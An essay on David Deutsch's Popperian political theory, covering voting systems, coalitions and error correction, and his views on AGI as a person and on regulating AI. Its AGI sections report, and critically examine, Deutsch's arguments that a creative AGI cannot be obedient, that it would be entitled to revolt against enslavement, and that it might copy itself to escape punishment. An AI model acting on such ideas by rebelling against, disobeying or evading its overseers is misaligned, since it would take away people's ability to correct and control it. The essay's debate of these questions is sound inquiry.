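# David Deutsch on error correction, the open society and AGI

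## What is Popper's criterion, and how does Deutsch use it to judge governments?

David Deutsch is a physicist at the University of Oxford who pioneered the theory of quantum computation and has written two books on science and philosophy for general readers. Karl Popper (1902–1994) was an Austrian-born philosopher who held that science grows by guesswork and criticism, and who defended democracy on similar grounds in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Deutsch takes from Popper a test for political institutions, which he calls Popper's criterion. It holds that institutions are good to the extent that they make it easy to detect bad rulers and policies and remove them without violence. Deutsch has used it mostly to judge constitutions and voting systems. The same outlook shapes his views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a program that can create new explanations and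 choose its own goals. He regards such a program as a person.

The criterion rests on fallibilism, the view that any of our ideas may be wrong and that no source of knowledge has final authority. Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), writing that fallibilists expect even their best explanations to contain mistakes, including some that nobody has noticed yet, and so are disposed to keep changing those explanations. People who think knowledge needs an authority behind it tend to try to protect it from change. In politics, they look for the right rulers and try to keep them in power. A fallibilist assumes that any rulers will make serious mistakes, and asks how people will discover those mistakes and what they can then do about them.

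### Popper's change of question

In *The open society and its enemies revisited* (1988), an article for *The Economist*, Popper argued that thinkers from Plato to Marx had asked the wrong question in asking who should rule. Plato's answer was the best people. In medieval Europe the answer was God, acting through legitimate kings, and later it was the people and then the workers. Each answer gives someone a right to rule, which becomes a problem when that ruler does something terrible. If the people are the rightful rulers, for example, it is hard to say what is wrong with a free vote to set up a dictatorship. Popper noted that under most constitutions a change of that size needs a majority of two-thirds or three-quarters, so in practice a simple majority is already not the source of all power.

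Popper's replacement question, which he first proposed in 1945, was how to constitute the state so that "bad rulers can be got rid of without bloodshed, without violence". He called this an almost technical problem. He saw the majority vote as the best device so far invented for dismissing a government, not as the will of a sovereign people, and he did not think that majorities are right, or even usually right. He based the case for democracy on the certain evil of dictatorship, even under kindly dictators, who take away everyone else's responsibility even when they govern well. For the same reason, he thought that no majority, however large, should have the power to give up the rule of law that lets people dismiss their government.

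Popper objected to more than the choice of rulers in Plato's *Republic*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he read it as a plan, partly inspired by Sparta, to stop all political and social change and make philosophy an enforcer of authority. An open society, in Popper's sense, lets its members criticise and change its rules and rulers.

In 1960 Popper made the same substitution in the theory of knowledge. He proposed that instead of asking for the best sources of knowledge, we ask how we can hope to detect and eliminate error. Deutsch's wording of the criterion combines the two questions. Good political institutions, he writes in *The Beginning of Infinity*, "make it as easy as possible to detect whether a ruler or policy" has gone wrong, and then to remove either without violence. Popper's 1988 formula covers only rulers, and Deutsch adds both policies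 and detection. Detection is important to his argument about elections, because voters could be very good at removing governments and still not know which of their policies had failed.

### Static societies and unstated knowledge

A constitution is only part of what lets people correct errors, and Deutsch thinks that for most of history the larger obstacle was culture. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he describes static societies, which survive by suppressing new ideas. Their customs and taboos enforce existing behaviour and punish criticism, and the ideas that last longest are those that disable their holders' critical faculties. Where people have a tradition of criticism, a lasting custom of questioning and improving ideas, the ideas that survive are more likely to be ones that stand up to questioning. Deutsch thinks the West is still in an unstable transition between the two conditions,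 with plenty of the older sort of idea remaining in how people raise children or judge each other's clothes.

He applies the distinction to Easter Island, whose people may have ruined their own forests. Everyone makes mistakes, Deutsch argues, so what needs explaining is why the islanders failed to correct theirs. He objects to unchanging societies even when they are comfortable. In *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), a conversation with the writer Sam Harris, he imagined a society a million times richer than ours in which everybody repeats the same rituals and nobody really suffers, and he said it seemed to him like hell. He also argued there that institutions that suppress the growth of moral knowledge are immoral, because they could be right only if somebody already possessed the final moral truth. If all moral knowledge is open to improvement, protecting the means of improving it matters more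 than protecting any single piece of it. Deutsch thinks it follows directly that slavery is an abomination.

Deutsch follows Popper in wanting to change bad institutions gradually rather than tear them up and start again. In April 2021 he told the economist Tyler Cowen that institutions consist mostly of knowledge that people share but can't state. His example was the US Supreme Court. He reckoned that some 90 percent of the institution lies in what hundreds of millions of Americans expect of courts, laws and government. Nobody can write all of that down, so nobody can redesign the institution from scratch. He also praised the eighteenth-century philosopher William Godwin, who, as Deutsch somewhat hesitantly recalled, thought a new Portuguese constitution would fail because it had arrived all at once, even though it contained what Godwin had advocated.

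Deutsch makes the same complaint about libertarians, with whom he otherwise has much in common. He told Cowen that even the patient ones know what they want society to look like in a hundred years. In his view, they make no allowance for the errors in whatever they set up, and correcting those errors is "much more important" than getting the design right at the start. But static societies also live by knowledge that nobody states, and criticism works best on ideas that somebody has put into words. Respect for inherited institutions can therefore protect their faults along with their wisdom, and Deutsch offers no rule for distinguishing the faults from the wisdom beyond trying small changes and seeing what happens.

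Deutsch applies the same idea to an old fear about democracy, that 51 percent of the voters will vote to take the property of the other 49. He accepts that this is "exactly what happens" when a country imposes voting and nothing else, but says it does not happen where people introduce voting gradually, inside a larger system of criticism and error correction. He thinks the 51 percent do have a right to take the property in some circumstances, but that whether they have this right is the wrong question. He says people should ask which institutions settle the matter, whether those institutions respect human rights, and whether they require the powerful to know things that nobody could know.

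This is historically plausible, since long-established democracies have not generally stripped their minorities of everything they own. But it does not specify which institutions protect minorities. Many Americans would name the courts, the bill of rights and the divided legislature, which are devices for stopping a majority from acting. Deutsch thinks such devices have serious drawbacks.

### What the voting paradoxes leave out

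In "Choices", a chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch attacks the ideal that a parliament should mirror the electorate. Most arguments about electoral systems are about fairness, and many people think a fair parliament would do this. Deutsch's argument uses mathematics that grew out of the problem of dividing seats in the US House of Representatives among the states.

Suppose ten seats must be divided among three states in proportion to population. The exact shares come out as fractions, so somebody has to round them. One natural rule gives each state the whole number in its share, then gives the leftover seats to the states with the largest fractional parts.

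| State | Population, then | Exact share | Seats | Population, now | Exact share | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 655 | 6.55 | 7 | 661 | 6.37 | 6 |
| B | 147 | 1.47 | 1 | 146 | 1.41 | 2 |
| C | 198 | 1.98 | 2 | 230 | 2.22 | 2 |

State A has grown and state B has shrunk, yet A has lost a seat to B. This happens because state C has grown rapidly, which reduces the other two states' shares and reduces the larger share by more. Mathematicians call this the population paradox. Michel Balinski and Peyton Young proved that every rule that always rounds each exact share up or down to a neighbouring whole number will sometimes produce the paradox. Avoiding it therefore means giving up that equally basic requirement.

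A better-known theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow concerns preferences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states it, no method can combine the preferences of two or more people over three or more alternatives into a collective preference while satisfying five conditions that each look reasonable. The simplest example of the problem is a cycle, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. The political scientist William Riker took the theorem as proof that populist democracy is impossible. The economist Amartya Sen concluded that rankings alone contain too little information for making good social choices.

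Deutsch draws a different lesson from these results, which all concern formulas for choosing from a fixed list of options. He thinks such formulas misdescribe how people decide, because they leave out the most important part, creating new options. A parliament deadlocked over three ways of paying for hospitals may reach agreement when a member thinks of a fourth, which no rule for adding up rankings could have supplied. On this view, a person who reasons well looks for the best explanation by conjecture and criticism rather than weighing how much support each rival has. Deutsch holds that a country should do the same, and therefore has no reason to want a government that blends everyone's opinions in proportion.

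Deutsch is right about what the theorems omit. But they weaken the case for proportional representation, the system in which parties receive seats in proportion to their votes, less than his use of them might suggest. The paradox in the table concerns one seat. Plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most votes in a district wins its seat, can miss a proportional result by hundreds of seats. Deutsch concedes that it does not reliably avoid the population paradox and can put a party in power when another has won far more votes. In Britain in 1951, Labour lost office despite winning more votes than the Conservatives. The theorems show that perfect proportionality is unattainable, but they don't refute the claim that some systems come much closer to it than others. Deutsch has to rely on Popper's criterion to argue that this closeness should not matter.

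### Why Deutsch prefers plurality voting

His central reason is that compromise policies teach people very little. For example, one party might want to cut a business tax to encourage investment, while its coalition partner wants to raise the tax to pay for railways, so they split the difference. If the economy then stagnates, the first party can say that the cut was too small, and the second can say that the railways never got their money. Neither idea has been tested, because the government carried out a policy that neither party believed in. A reader commenting on Club Troppo's *Ideas, hacks, representation by sampling and political theory* (2022) similarly summarised a video by Deutsch as arguing that one party should carry out its programme without much compromise, so that voters can hold it wholly responsible for the result.

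In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that plurality voting usually lets voters remove a party from power. It over-represents the two largest parties, so one of them normally wins a majority and governs alone, and the losers have no share of power. Under proportional representation, some members of the old coalition usually join the new one. Deutsch also expects parties to have a strong incentive to find better ideas when they must persuade a substantial part of the population to get any share of power. He recommends plurality voting only for "advanced political cultures".

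Coalitions can also give a party power out of proportion to its support. Suppose three parties hold 45, 40 and 15 percent of the seats. No party has a majority alone, but any two have one together, so the smallest party has as many ways into government as the largest. If the smallest party then loses two-thirds of its support, leaving the chamber at 48, 47 and 5, any two parties still make a majority and the smallest can still choose the prime minister.

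Deutsch made this point in 2011, when Britain held a referendum on the Alternative Vote, a system in which voters rank the candidates in their district. Samizdata's *David Deutsch against AV* (2011) reports his argument that coalitions let the third party decide who governs while making it almost impossible for voters to influence that party, which therefore never learns from experience. Several readers of the site replied that his argument doesn't fit the Alternative Vote, which Australia uses for its lower house and which is not proportional, since it still elects one member per district. One of them also pointed out that the third party has this power only if the two big parties refuse to work with each other, and that parties with 45 and 40 percent may well have more in common than either has with the third.

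Popper had reached much the same view of proportional representation in his *Economist* article, for slightly different reasons. He wanted election day to be a "Day of Judgment" on a government that was fully responsible for what it had done. When there are many parties, he argued, voters expect a coalition however they vote, a loss of 5 or 10 percent looks like a temporary dip in popularity, and a rejected government may stay in power by finding a small partner. He thought defeat in a two-party system was painful enough to make a party rethink its aims. He also disliked the way proportional representation binds members of parliament to their parties, and said this alone was sufficient reason to reject it. Deutsch adds the idea that a policy is a trial from which a country can learn.

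Cowen objected that a coalition might be a better Popperian mechanism than a general election, because each party keeps watch on its partners and politicians know far more than voters do about what a government is doing. He mentioned that the Netherlands, which typically has coalitions, is richer than the United Kingdom. Deutsch answered that coalition politicians spend their energy on what to offer one another. He said such comparisons between countries are hard to resolve because there is no control group or agreed way of deciding what is being tested.

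That reply weakens his own argument. If nobody can learn about coalitions from the Dutch record without a control group, it is not obvious how British voters can learn about a tax policy from five years of one-party government, since they have no control group either. Deutsch also called Israel, with its very proportional system, the worst example of what he had in mind, then admitted that he couldn't explain why the country is so effective in emergencies. His claim still holds in a modest form, because a single governing party can't blame coalition partners, though it has many other excuses.

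### Britain and the United States

A constitution can blur responsibility even without coalitions. In the interview *David Deutsch – AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether the American system fails Popper's criterion, since Congress had obstructed the border wall with Mexico and the country never learned whether it would have worked. Deutsch agreed that this was a big defect. He says the founders wanted to keep the British constitution but had to do without the king. An elected president would have a democratic legitimacy that the king by then lacked, so they needed something stronger than tradition to stop him from seizing power, and they built checks and balances. Deutsch admires the result as an intellectual achievement, but he says that under it responsibility "is dissipated" and nobody is ever to blame for anything. He thinks no system assigns blame better than Britain's,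 where it falls on the government.

Deutsch did not accept Patel's suggestion that a stronger president might be the remedy, since much of any constitution is unstated and a single change would not fix it. He also did not claim that the British system was close to optimal. After the Brexit referendum, the government, parliament and the courts all blamed one another until an election produced a majority.

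Deutsch's preferences almost all fit majoritarian rather than consensus democracy. A paper from the Parliament of Australia describes majoritarian democracy as concentrating power in one-party cabinets backed by disproportional elections, and consensus democracy as sharing and limiting power through broad coalitions and proportional representation. Defenders of the consensus model know that critics accuse it of blurring responsibility. New America's *Can Proportional Representation Lead to Better Governance* lists this among the standard fears that reformers have to answer before Americans will consider a change.

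Political scientists have tested part of the argument. G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten (1993), in *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting*, compared elections in nineteen industrial democracies and found that voters punished governments for a bad economy more consistently where responsibility was clear. Coalitions, minority governments and opposition control of a second chamber all made it less clear. Sara Hobolt, James Tilley and Susan Banducci (2013), in *Clarity of Responsibility*, used European surveys to separate the cohesion of the government from the formal division of power between institutions, which earlier work had combined. They found that only cohesion affected whether people voted on the government's performance. This supports Deutsch's view of coalitions more than his complaint about checks and balances, although evidence from Europe can't settle a question about Washington.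 Both studies measure whether voters punish governments, and neither shows that countries learn which policies work.

Switzerland is hard to place in a simple ranking. It does badly on removing rulers, because nearly the same group of parties has shared its government since 1959. But Swiss citizens can strike down individual laws by referendum, and this counts in Switzerland's favor under Deutsch's version of the criterion, which covers policies as well as rulers.

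The British election of July 2024 shows a strength and a weakness of plurality voting. The Conservatives had governed for fourteen years, alone or as the senior partner in a coalition. They fell from 365 seats at the previous election to 121 and left office the next day. In 2021, Cowen had asked Deutsch whether one party's repeated wins meant that error correction in Britain had weakened, and Deutsch had said no. The 2024 result supports his answer as far as removing rulers is concerned. Safe seats, the usual objection to plurality voting, gave less protection than usual. The former prime minister Liz Truss, whose tax-cutting budget had collapsed within weeks in 2022, lost a district she had held by more than 26,000 votes.

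The choice of a replacement is harder to defend. Labour won about 34 percent of the vote and 63 percent of the seats. It had lost in 2017 with 40 percent, and its share had risen by less than two points since its heavy defeat in 2019. The main change was that the Conservative vote collapsed. Much of it went to Reform UK, which won 14 percent of the vote and five seats. In Truss's old district, the winner got only about 27 percent. Deutsch's argument about incentives is that parties must persuade a substantial part of the population or stay out of power, but with turnout at about 60 percent, Labour won with the votes of about one registered voter in five.

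Popper had asked for a two-party system, "or at least for an approximation to it", and his reasoning depends on that condition. When two parties compete, a government that most voters want to dismiss will nearly always fall. With five parties, the result depends on how the opposition vote splits. A split like the one that gave Labour its majority in 2024 could keep an unpopular government in office with two-thirds of the voters against it.

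## Why does Deutsch say an AGI should join society as a person?

Deutsch's political theory is about people, who make mistakes and can criticise one another, and he thinks an AGI would be a person. He gave his reasons in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), an essay for *Possible Minds*, John Brockman's collection on AI. In 2023 he defended them against the psychologist Steven Pinker in a conversation that the podcaster Joseph Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. His argument starts from a fairly secure result about computers and ends with a much more disputable claim about how to treat an AGI.

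### From universal computers to people

The result is universality, the property of a computer that can run any program another computer can, given enough time and memory. An ordinary laptop has it for most practical purposes. Deutsch extended the idea in his physics work, where he argues that a universal computer can carry out any computation that any physical object can. A brain is a physical object, so if thinking is a kind of computation, some program would make a computer think as people do, and AGI is possible. Deutsch adds that nothing could go beyond AGI, because no program can exceed the range of a universal machine. Human brains can therefore think anything an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which he expects people to overcome by using the same hardware as AGIs.

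None of this explains how to write an AGI program. Deutsch told Pinker that once computers are large enough, the real difficulty is creating the knowledge needed to write one. He also doesn't present the argument as a deduction from Popper. In *Deutsch Files III*, he disowned a quotation circulating on Twitter in which he supposedly said that Popper proves AI can't be superintelligent.

The claim that brains and AGIs are equals requires people to be universal too, but many people can't do things that others find easy. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked Deutsch whether people who struggle with simple tasks could ever explain quantum computing. Deutsch accepted that brain damage can be a hardware problem. But if 24 percent of the population can't extract information from a driver's licence, he said, the fault is "definitely" in the software. The percentage alone doesn't show this, because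 hardware faults can be just as common. At least as many people are short-sighted, which is a fault in the eye.

Deutsch uses the word "thinking" only for processes that create explanations. A child who learns to make fire by watching an adult has to guess what the groove in the wood and the dry kindling are for. Most first guesses are wrong, so the child also needs a way to criticise and replace them. Deutsch argues that Bayesian updating, which adjusts the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in, can choose among existing guesses but cannot produce a new one. He holds that any thinker, whatever it is made of, would have to work by Popper's method of conjecture and criticism, and he therefore calls all thinkers people.

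Deutsch contrasts an AGI with a chess program. Since Alan Turing designed the first chess program in 1948, he writes, programmers have improved these programs by restricting them ever more tightly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could also learn chess, but it could refuse to play, or abandon a winning position for a more interesting one. Deutsch sees objectives as ideas like any others, which a thinker revises as it goes along, so nobody could know in advance which ideas an AGI would never consider.

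### The machine that could not think of uranium

Deutsch thinks that any list of the kinds of knowledge a machine may consider will sooner or later leave out something essential. If we want a machine to be creative, he told Pinker, "then it can't be obedient". Suppose that engineers in 1900 had built a machine to work out how to generate as much electricity as people would want in 2000, and had kept it safe by letting it consider only the kinds of knowledge that seemed relevant. Physicists had just discovered radioactivity, but nobody would have expected the answer to involve the uranium atom, so the machine would have been unable to consider uranium and could never have invented nuclear power.

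Pinker was willing to leave the machine's knowledge unrestricted, but he asked why its goals should be unrestricted too. A thermostat has a goal without having an opinion about it, and a much cleverer system might search anywhere for a new cure or melody even if its only goal was to produce one. Deutsch replied that a creative system always has conflicting goals. The machine of 1900 would need values to decide whether to pursue steam engines, electrochemistry or solar energy. If it couldn't change those values, it would get stuck once it had explored everything they allowed.

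This reply is weaker than the uranium example. Steam and sunlight are both means of making electricity, so the machine could switch between them without ever questioning the goal of making electricity. Deutsch needs to show that the final goal has to be open to revision too, and sometimes it does. An engineer who is asked for more electricity may find that the customers really want warm houses, and decide to insulate them. Pinker could answer that the engineers should have given the machine the broader goal of serving the customers. But the broader a goal is, the more it depends on judgements about what is good for people, and nobody knows how to write those down without mistakes. A machine that can't question its instructions can't correct those mistakes. This is Deutsch's best argument against fixed goals, and it comes mainly from fallibilism.

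There is also plenty of evidence that creative people can be obedient. Andrei Tupolev designed a successful Soviet bomber while he was a prisoner of the secret police. Deutsch could correctly reply that Tupolev was still capable of disobeying, but Tupolev nevertheless produced the bomber the state wanted. The static societies of prehistory raise a similar difficulty. Deutsch believes that for hundreds of thousands of years their members used their creativity to learn complicated customs from their elders. They were creative enough to learn a language, but so obedient that they invented almost nothing. So a mind can be both creative and obedient, though progress suffers badly. These examples are still consistent with the weaker claim that obedience limits what a mind can discover, though how severely may depend on the task.

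### Upbringing, rights and the courts

Deutsch thinks that making an AGI would be much more like raising a child than like other programming. An AGI would have no fixed specification to test it against, and constant external rewards and punishments would be "poison" to its thinking. He considers it wonderful to build a program that plays chess, but thinks that building an AGI that can't help playing chess would be as immoral as raising a child to be unable to choose a path in life. He also opposes trying to evolve AGIs from simpler programs in a virtual world, because nobody knows how to do that without causing vast suffering, or how to stop the result from being a static society.

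Deutsch concludes that AGIs should have full "human" rights and the same cultural membership as humans. He told Pinker that creating an AGI without giving it the means to join our society would be a crime against both the AGI and humanity. He said that when people are on the brink of making one, it would be imperative to "tweak our laws", including those on education. He did not say what the new laws should contain, and "tweak" may be too modest a word. For example, if an AGI copied itself a thousand times before an election, the country would have to decide how many votes it had.

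Pinker asked whether an AGI with these rights would be conscious, and he doubts that we could ever find out whether a machine feels anything. Deutsch thinks universality already gives the answer, because a computer can simulate whatever the chemicals in a brain do. In his view, anyone who says that the brain has feelings and the simulation has none believes in a mind separate from the physical world. Pinker replied that experience might depend on the material a brain is made of, which wouldn't require a nonphysical mind, and that a simulation could go through all the motions with "no one home". Universality doesn't settle the disagreement, because it implies only that a machine could process information exactly as a person does. Deutsch also has to assume that this is all there is to having a mind.

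An AGI with rights would still be subject to the law. In the same collection, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that punishment can't work on robots, because anything with a backup copy has little to fear from imprisonment or even from being dismantled. Deutsch answers that copying uses up resources, since a running copy needs hardware and a share of the original's possessions. Courts could fine a criminal AGI to reduce the resources it has. An AGI that copied itself to escape the consequences of its crimes would be much like a gangster boss who sends minions to commit crimes and take the blame, and the law already has ways of dealing with that. Deutsch would let a court punish an AGI for committing fraud, but he would not let its makers build it to be incapable of thinking about fraud. Still, fines only work on an AGI that has its own property, and prosecutors often find it hard to prove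 what a gangster boss ordered.

### Slave revolts and teenagers

Deutsch writes that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". He told Pinker that making AGIs perform huge computations for us would be slavery, and that the only outcome he could see was a slave revolt. He considers such a revolt the most plausible way for AGI to cause a catastrophe. In his essay he says that an AGI in this position would be morally entitled to rebel. On this view, people who try to make AGI safe by controlling what it can think would create the danger they fear. He guesses that we will not make that mistake.

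Pinker asked why a powerful computer would care whether it was a slave. Slaveholders' claims that their slaves were contented were false because slaves had human desires, but a machine has only the desires that somebody builds into it. Brockman's introduction to Pinker's essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, quotes him as blaming despotism on natural selection in one species of primate rather than on intelligence. Deutsch said that he wouldn't call a permanently contented servant a general intelligence, which makes his prediction partly true by definition. If somebody builds a machine that invents new medicines on request for fifty years and never objects, its owners will have what they wanted, even though Deutsch can say that it was never an AGI.

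Pinker's point about evolution creates a different problem for Deutsch, who compares the fear of rogue AGIs to the old fear that rebellious young people will abandon their culture's moral values. Natural selection probably helps explain why children usually come to care about other people, just as it helps explain the lust for power. A program would have no such inheritance unless its makers supplied one. Deutsch would presumably answer that people's ideas matter far more than their genes, as he argued against Pinker later in the same conversation. If he is wrong about that, a good upbringing may do much less for an AGI than for a child.

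Deutsch told Pinker that we are "incredibly good" at bringing up children safely, since at most one in 100 million "or something" becomes a serious danger to society. He expects we could do even better with AGIs, because the people who make the first one will have a stake in society and will know they are doing something new. He credited traditions of criticism, recalled the failed prediction that 51 percent of voters would ruin the other 49 percent, and said that exactly the same would apply to an AGI. So Deutsch himself extends this part of his political theory to AGI, though he did not mention Popper's criterion about removing bad rulers.

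About 130 million children are born each year, so his estimate amounts to roughly one dangerous person a year worldwide. Murderers are far more common, so he must have meant people who threaten civilisation itself. Even so, the low figure may reflect lack of opportunity as much as good character, since most people who would like to destroy a civilisation never get the means to do it. Children also grow up in different families, so their parents' mistakes are largely independent. If a company brings up one AGI badly and then makes a million copies, every copy has the same fault. Deutsch would regard selling those copies as a slave trade, but a free AGI with enough money could also spread the fault by copying itself.

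### Would an AGI's morals improve?

Many people who worry about AGI accept the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. His example is a superintelligence that turns the planet into paper clips. Pinker thinks such stories are preposterous, yet he holds a version of the thesis. In an essay that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), Pinker wrote that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent and has to be built into a system from outside, an idea he associates with David Hume. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that engineers will therefore produce better and better gadgets but no all-powerful superintelligence.

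Deutsch rejects the idea that goals are separate from knowledge. He regards morality as knowledge that people can improve, so he thinks a mind that can correct its ideas about physics can also correct its ideas about ethics. He adds that forcing a person's creativity to serve a single obsession makes it less able to deal with unforeseen difficulties. On this view, a machine that cared only about paper clips would be bad at overcoming the people who tried to stop it. As evidence, he cites prehistory, when suppressing new ideas led to stagnation.

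Deutsch's argument doesn't establish that AGIs will converge on a decent morality by themselves, and much of what he says counts against it. He expects some AGIs to be criminals and enemies of civilisation. He also describes prehistoric people as "monstrously inhuman" in what they thought, even after they had the full mental potential of modern humans. The ability to correct moral errors evidently did them very little good without a culture that let them use it, which is why he insists that AGIs should be members of our culture.

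The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, while Deutsch mostly describes what would happen to a mind brought up well in an open society. The two views conflict over whether a mind with a bad and unchanging goal could also be highly capable. People can be good at correcting technical errors while serving terrible ends. Deutsch mentioned to Pinker that Japan had developed biological weapons of mass destruction and used them on China. Regimes that suppress criticism can kill a great many people, even if they perhaps lose in the end.

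Pinker would avoid the problem by building AIs as specialised tools instead of agents, since he sees no reason why one system should both write and drive. Deutsch answered that his washing machine contains a universal computer, because programming a general chip became cheaper than designing a special circuit. Recent evidence supports Deutsch on specialisation. Replying to Pinker in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that the models that are best at translating are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills. But people still use these models largely as tools, giving them tasks and expecting them to do as they are told. The models have broad abilities but lack the freedom to choose their own goals, which Deutsch thinks true generality requires.

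### Why present systems do not count

Deutsch said in 2019 that giving Siri humiliating tasks might be weird but could not harm it. In 2023 he told Pinker he did not think ChatGPT was creative. Pinker disagreed, and reminded Deutsch that he had put one of its poems about electrons on his own website. Deutsch replied that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before. He saw no sign of AGI on the horizon, and compared research on AGI safety to research on the safety of starships.

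On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch what would change his mind. Altman was on stage in Berlin, where the publisher Mathias Döpfner surprised him by connecting Deutsch from Oxford, according to TelecomLive's *Would that be enough to convince you*. Windows Central reports that Altman imagined a future GPT-8 that worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it had done so, including the problems it had been thinking about and why it had chosen that one. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes."

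Deutsch considered the story essential, though much of the coverage took him to be agreeing that solving quantum gravity would be enough. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes his explanation that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", and that we know people are general intelligences by telling their story. That fits his 2019 essay, which rejected any fixed test for AGI but agreed with Turing that we would know one when we saw it. But language models are very good at telling stories. A model could give a moving account of why it chose quantum gravity when an employee had typed in the question, so a judge would have to check what had happened as well as listen to the account.

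A mathematical proof from 2026 is a harder case than a poem about electrons. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer code, which other mathematicians have checked by machine. Alberto Romero reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

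By Deutsch's standards, this would probably not make Claude a person. Alpöge had been drawn to the problem since he was a student, and Claude worked on it because he did. A formal proof also has a fixed criterion of success, like a game of chess. This one shows that the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians don't yet have much idea why.

But the result counts against the argument that creativity and obedience are incompatible. Mathematicians had failed for more than a century and a half to find the ideas that the proof needed, and nobody could have listed them in advance. Claude supplied one of them while working towards a goal that somebody else had chosen. Because Alpöge guided the work, it is hard to say how far a model could have got alone, and a theory of quantum gravity would need physical explanations that no proof checker can verify. Even so, Pinker's picture of a system that thinks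 freely in pursuit of a fixed goal looks more plausible than it did in 2023. If such systems keep making discoveries, Deutsch will have to classify some very powerful machines as AI rather than AGI, and his plan for welcoming AGIs into society will not apply to them.

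## What does Deutsch say about banning, pausing or regulating AI?

Deutsch thinks today's systems are AI and not AGI, and his advice about regulating them is fairly conventional. In the 2023 conversation with Pinker, Walker mentioned an estimate that the world had about 300 AI researchers for every one working on the safety of AGI, and asked whether that was the right ratio. Pinker saw no need for a separate group of safety researchers. He said nobody puts brakes and a steering wheel in a car as a safety measure, because doing what the driver wants is part of what makes it a car. Deutsch agreed, "so long as we're talking about AI".

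Deutsch's own example was driverless cars. Voters and politicians first argue about how safe the cars must be. Killing fewer people than human drivers do is apparently not good enough, so they may demand ten or a hundred times fewer deaths. Once they agree on a standard, engineers can meet it, and Deutsch sees nothing deep in the process. He doesn't expect any technology to be completely safe, and recalled that an early steam locomotive killed a member of parliament (William Huskisson, at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1830). He also thinks people can sometimes reasonably reject a car that is a hundred times safer than a human driver, because it killed somebody in a horrible way that no human driver would. So he accepts that the law may require far more of machines than of people, and for reasons other than the number of deaths.

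Cars are a favourable example, though, because officials can count deaths per mile and a car can only hurt people near it. A language model that is good at breaking into computers can hurt people anywhere, and how much harm it does depends on who uses it. Politicians can still set a standard for such a model, but engineers may not know how to show that the model meets it.

Deutsch gives a different answer about AGI, which he compares to starships. Nobody knows what technology starships will use, so nobody can say what their drawbacks will be or how to deal with them. He called his disagreement with Pinker about AGI purely theoretical, with no practical consequences for hiring safety staff. He described the fear of AI doom as a passing fashion, and said he didn't want to lose ChatGPT just because somebody thought it was going to kill us.

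The comparison holds only if AGI owes little to present systems. If AGI develops from those systems, then people who study how they go wrong are already studying an early design. Deutsch also wants countries to change their laws when somebody is on the brink of making an AGI. But he rejects any fixed test for AGI, and if its design is as mysterious as a starship's, it is hard to see how legislators would know when somebody was that close.

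### The presumption against stopping research

Deutsch's main answers about stopping research date from 2022 and 2023. He doesn't seem to have commented publicly since then on particular AI laws or on proposals to pause AI.

Walker asked both men whether they could name a technology whose development it would be reasonable to halt or slow. Pinker suggested gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Deutsch said yes in principle but couldn't think of an example himself. He accepted that gain-of-function research might justify a moratorium "under some circumstances", but objected that not everybody obeys a moratorium, and that bad actors certainly won't if they can gain a military advantage by ignoring it.

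His view has some historical support. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme. But Pinker wondered whether a society could avoid some dangerous technologies simply by never funding them. He noted that nobody has set up a Manhattan Project to trigger tsunamis with explosives on the sea floor, and that perhaps nobody would have built an atomic bomb in the 1940s without the fear that the Nazis were building one. Deutsch replied that the secret would have got out by now anyway. Countries like North Korea would have the bomb, and they would be much more dangerous if the West didn't. Not having an earlier programme would only have delayed them, by a fixed amount whose cost falls with time.

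But a delay can be very valuable. Deutsch said that nuclear weapons in the hands of "the good guys" give us decades to suppress dangerous states. A few years might likewise be valuable for learning how to control a new technology, provided the moratorium delays the dangerous states as well as the careful ones. His objection is strongest against a moratorium that nobody can verify. Training the most capable AI models currently takes very large data centres, which are harder to hide than a biology laboratory. However, the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling, as he would expect.

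Deutsch's uranium example was about what a machine may think, but it applies equally to a government deciding which research to forbid. The government can't know which knowledge a problem will need. Deutsch told Pinker that winning the Second World War took pure mathematics and crossword-solving. But the argument has a limit, because nobody can know in advance which knowledge will prove disastrous either. As an absolute rule, it would also rule out the moratorium on gain-of-function research that Deutsch was prepared to consider.

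Deutsch distinguishes halting research from keeping it secret. He said the Manhattan Project had to be secret because a weapon that everybody has isn't effective. This is a significant concession for somebody who values criticism so highly. Although the physicists at Los Alamos could find mistakes in one another's calculations, voters couldn't criticise a project they had never heard of.

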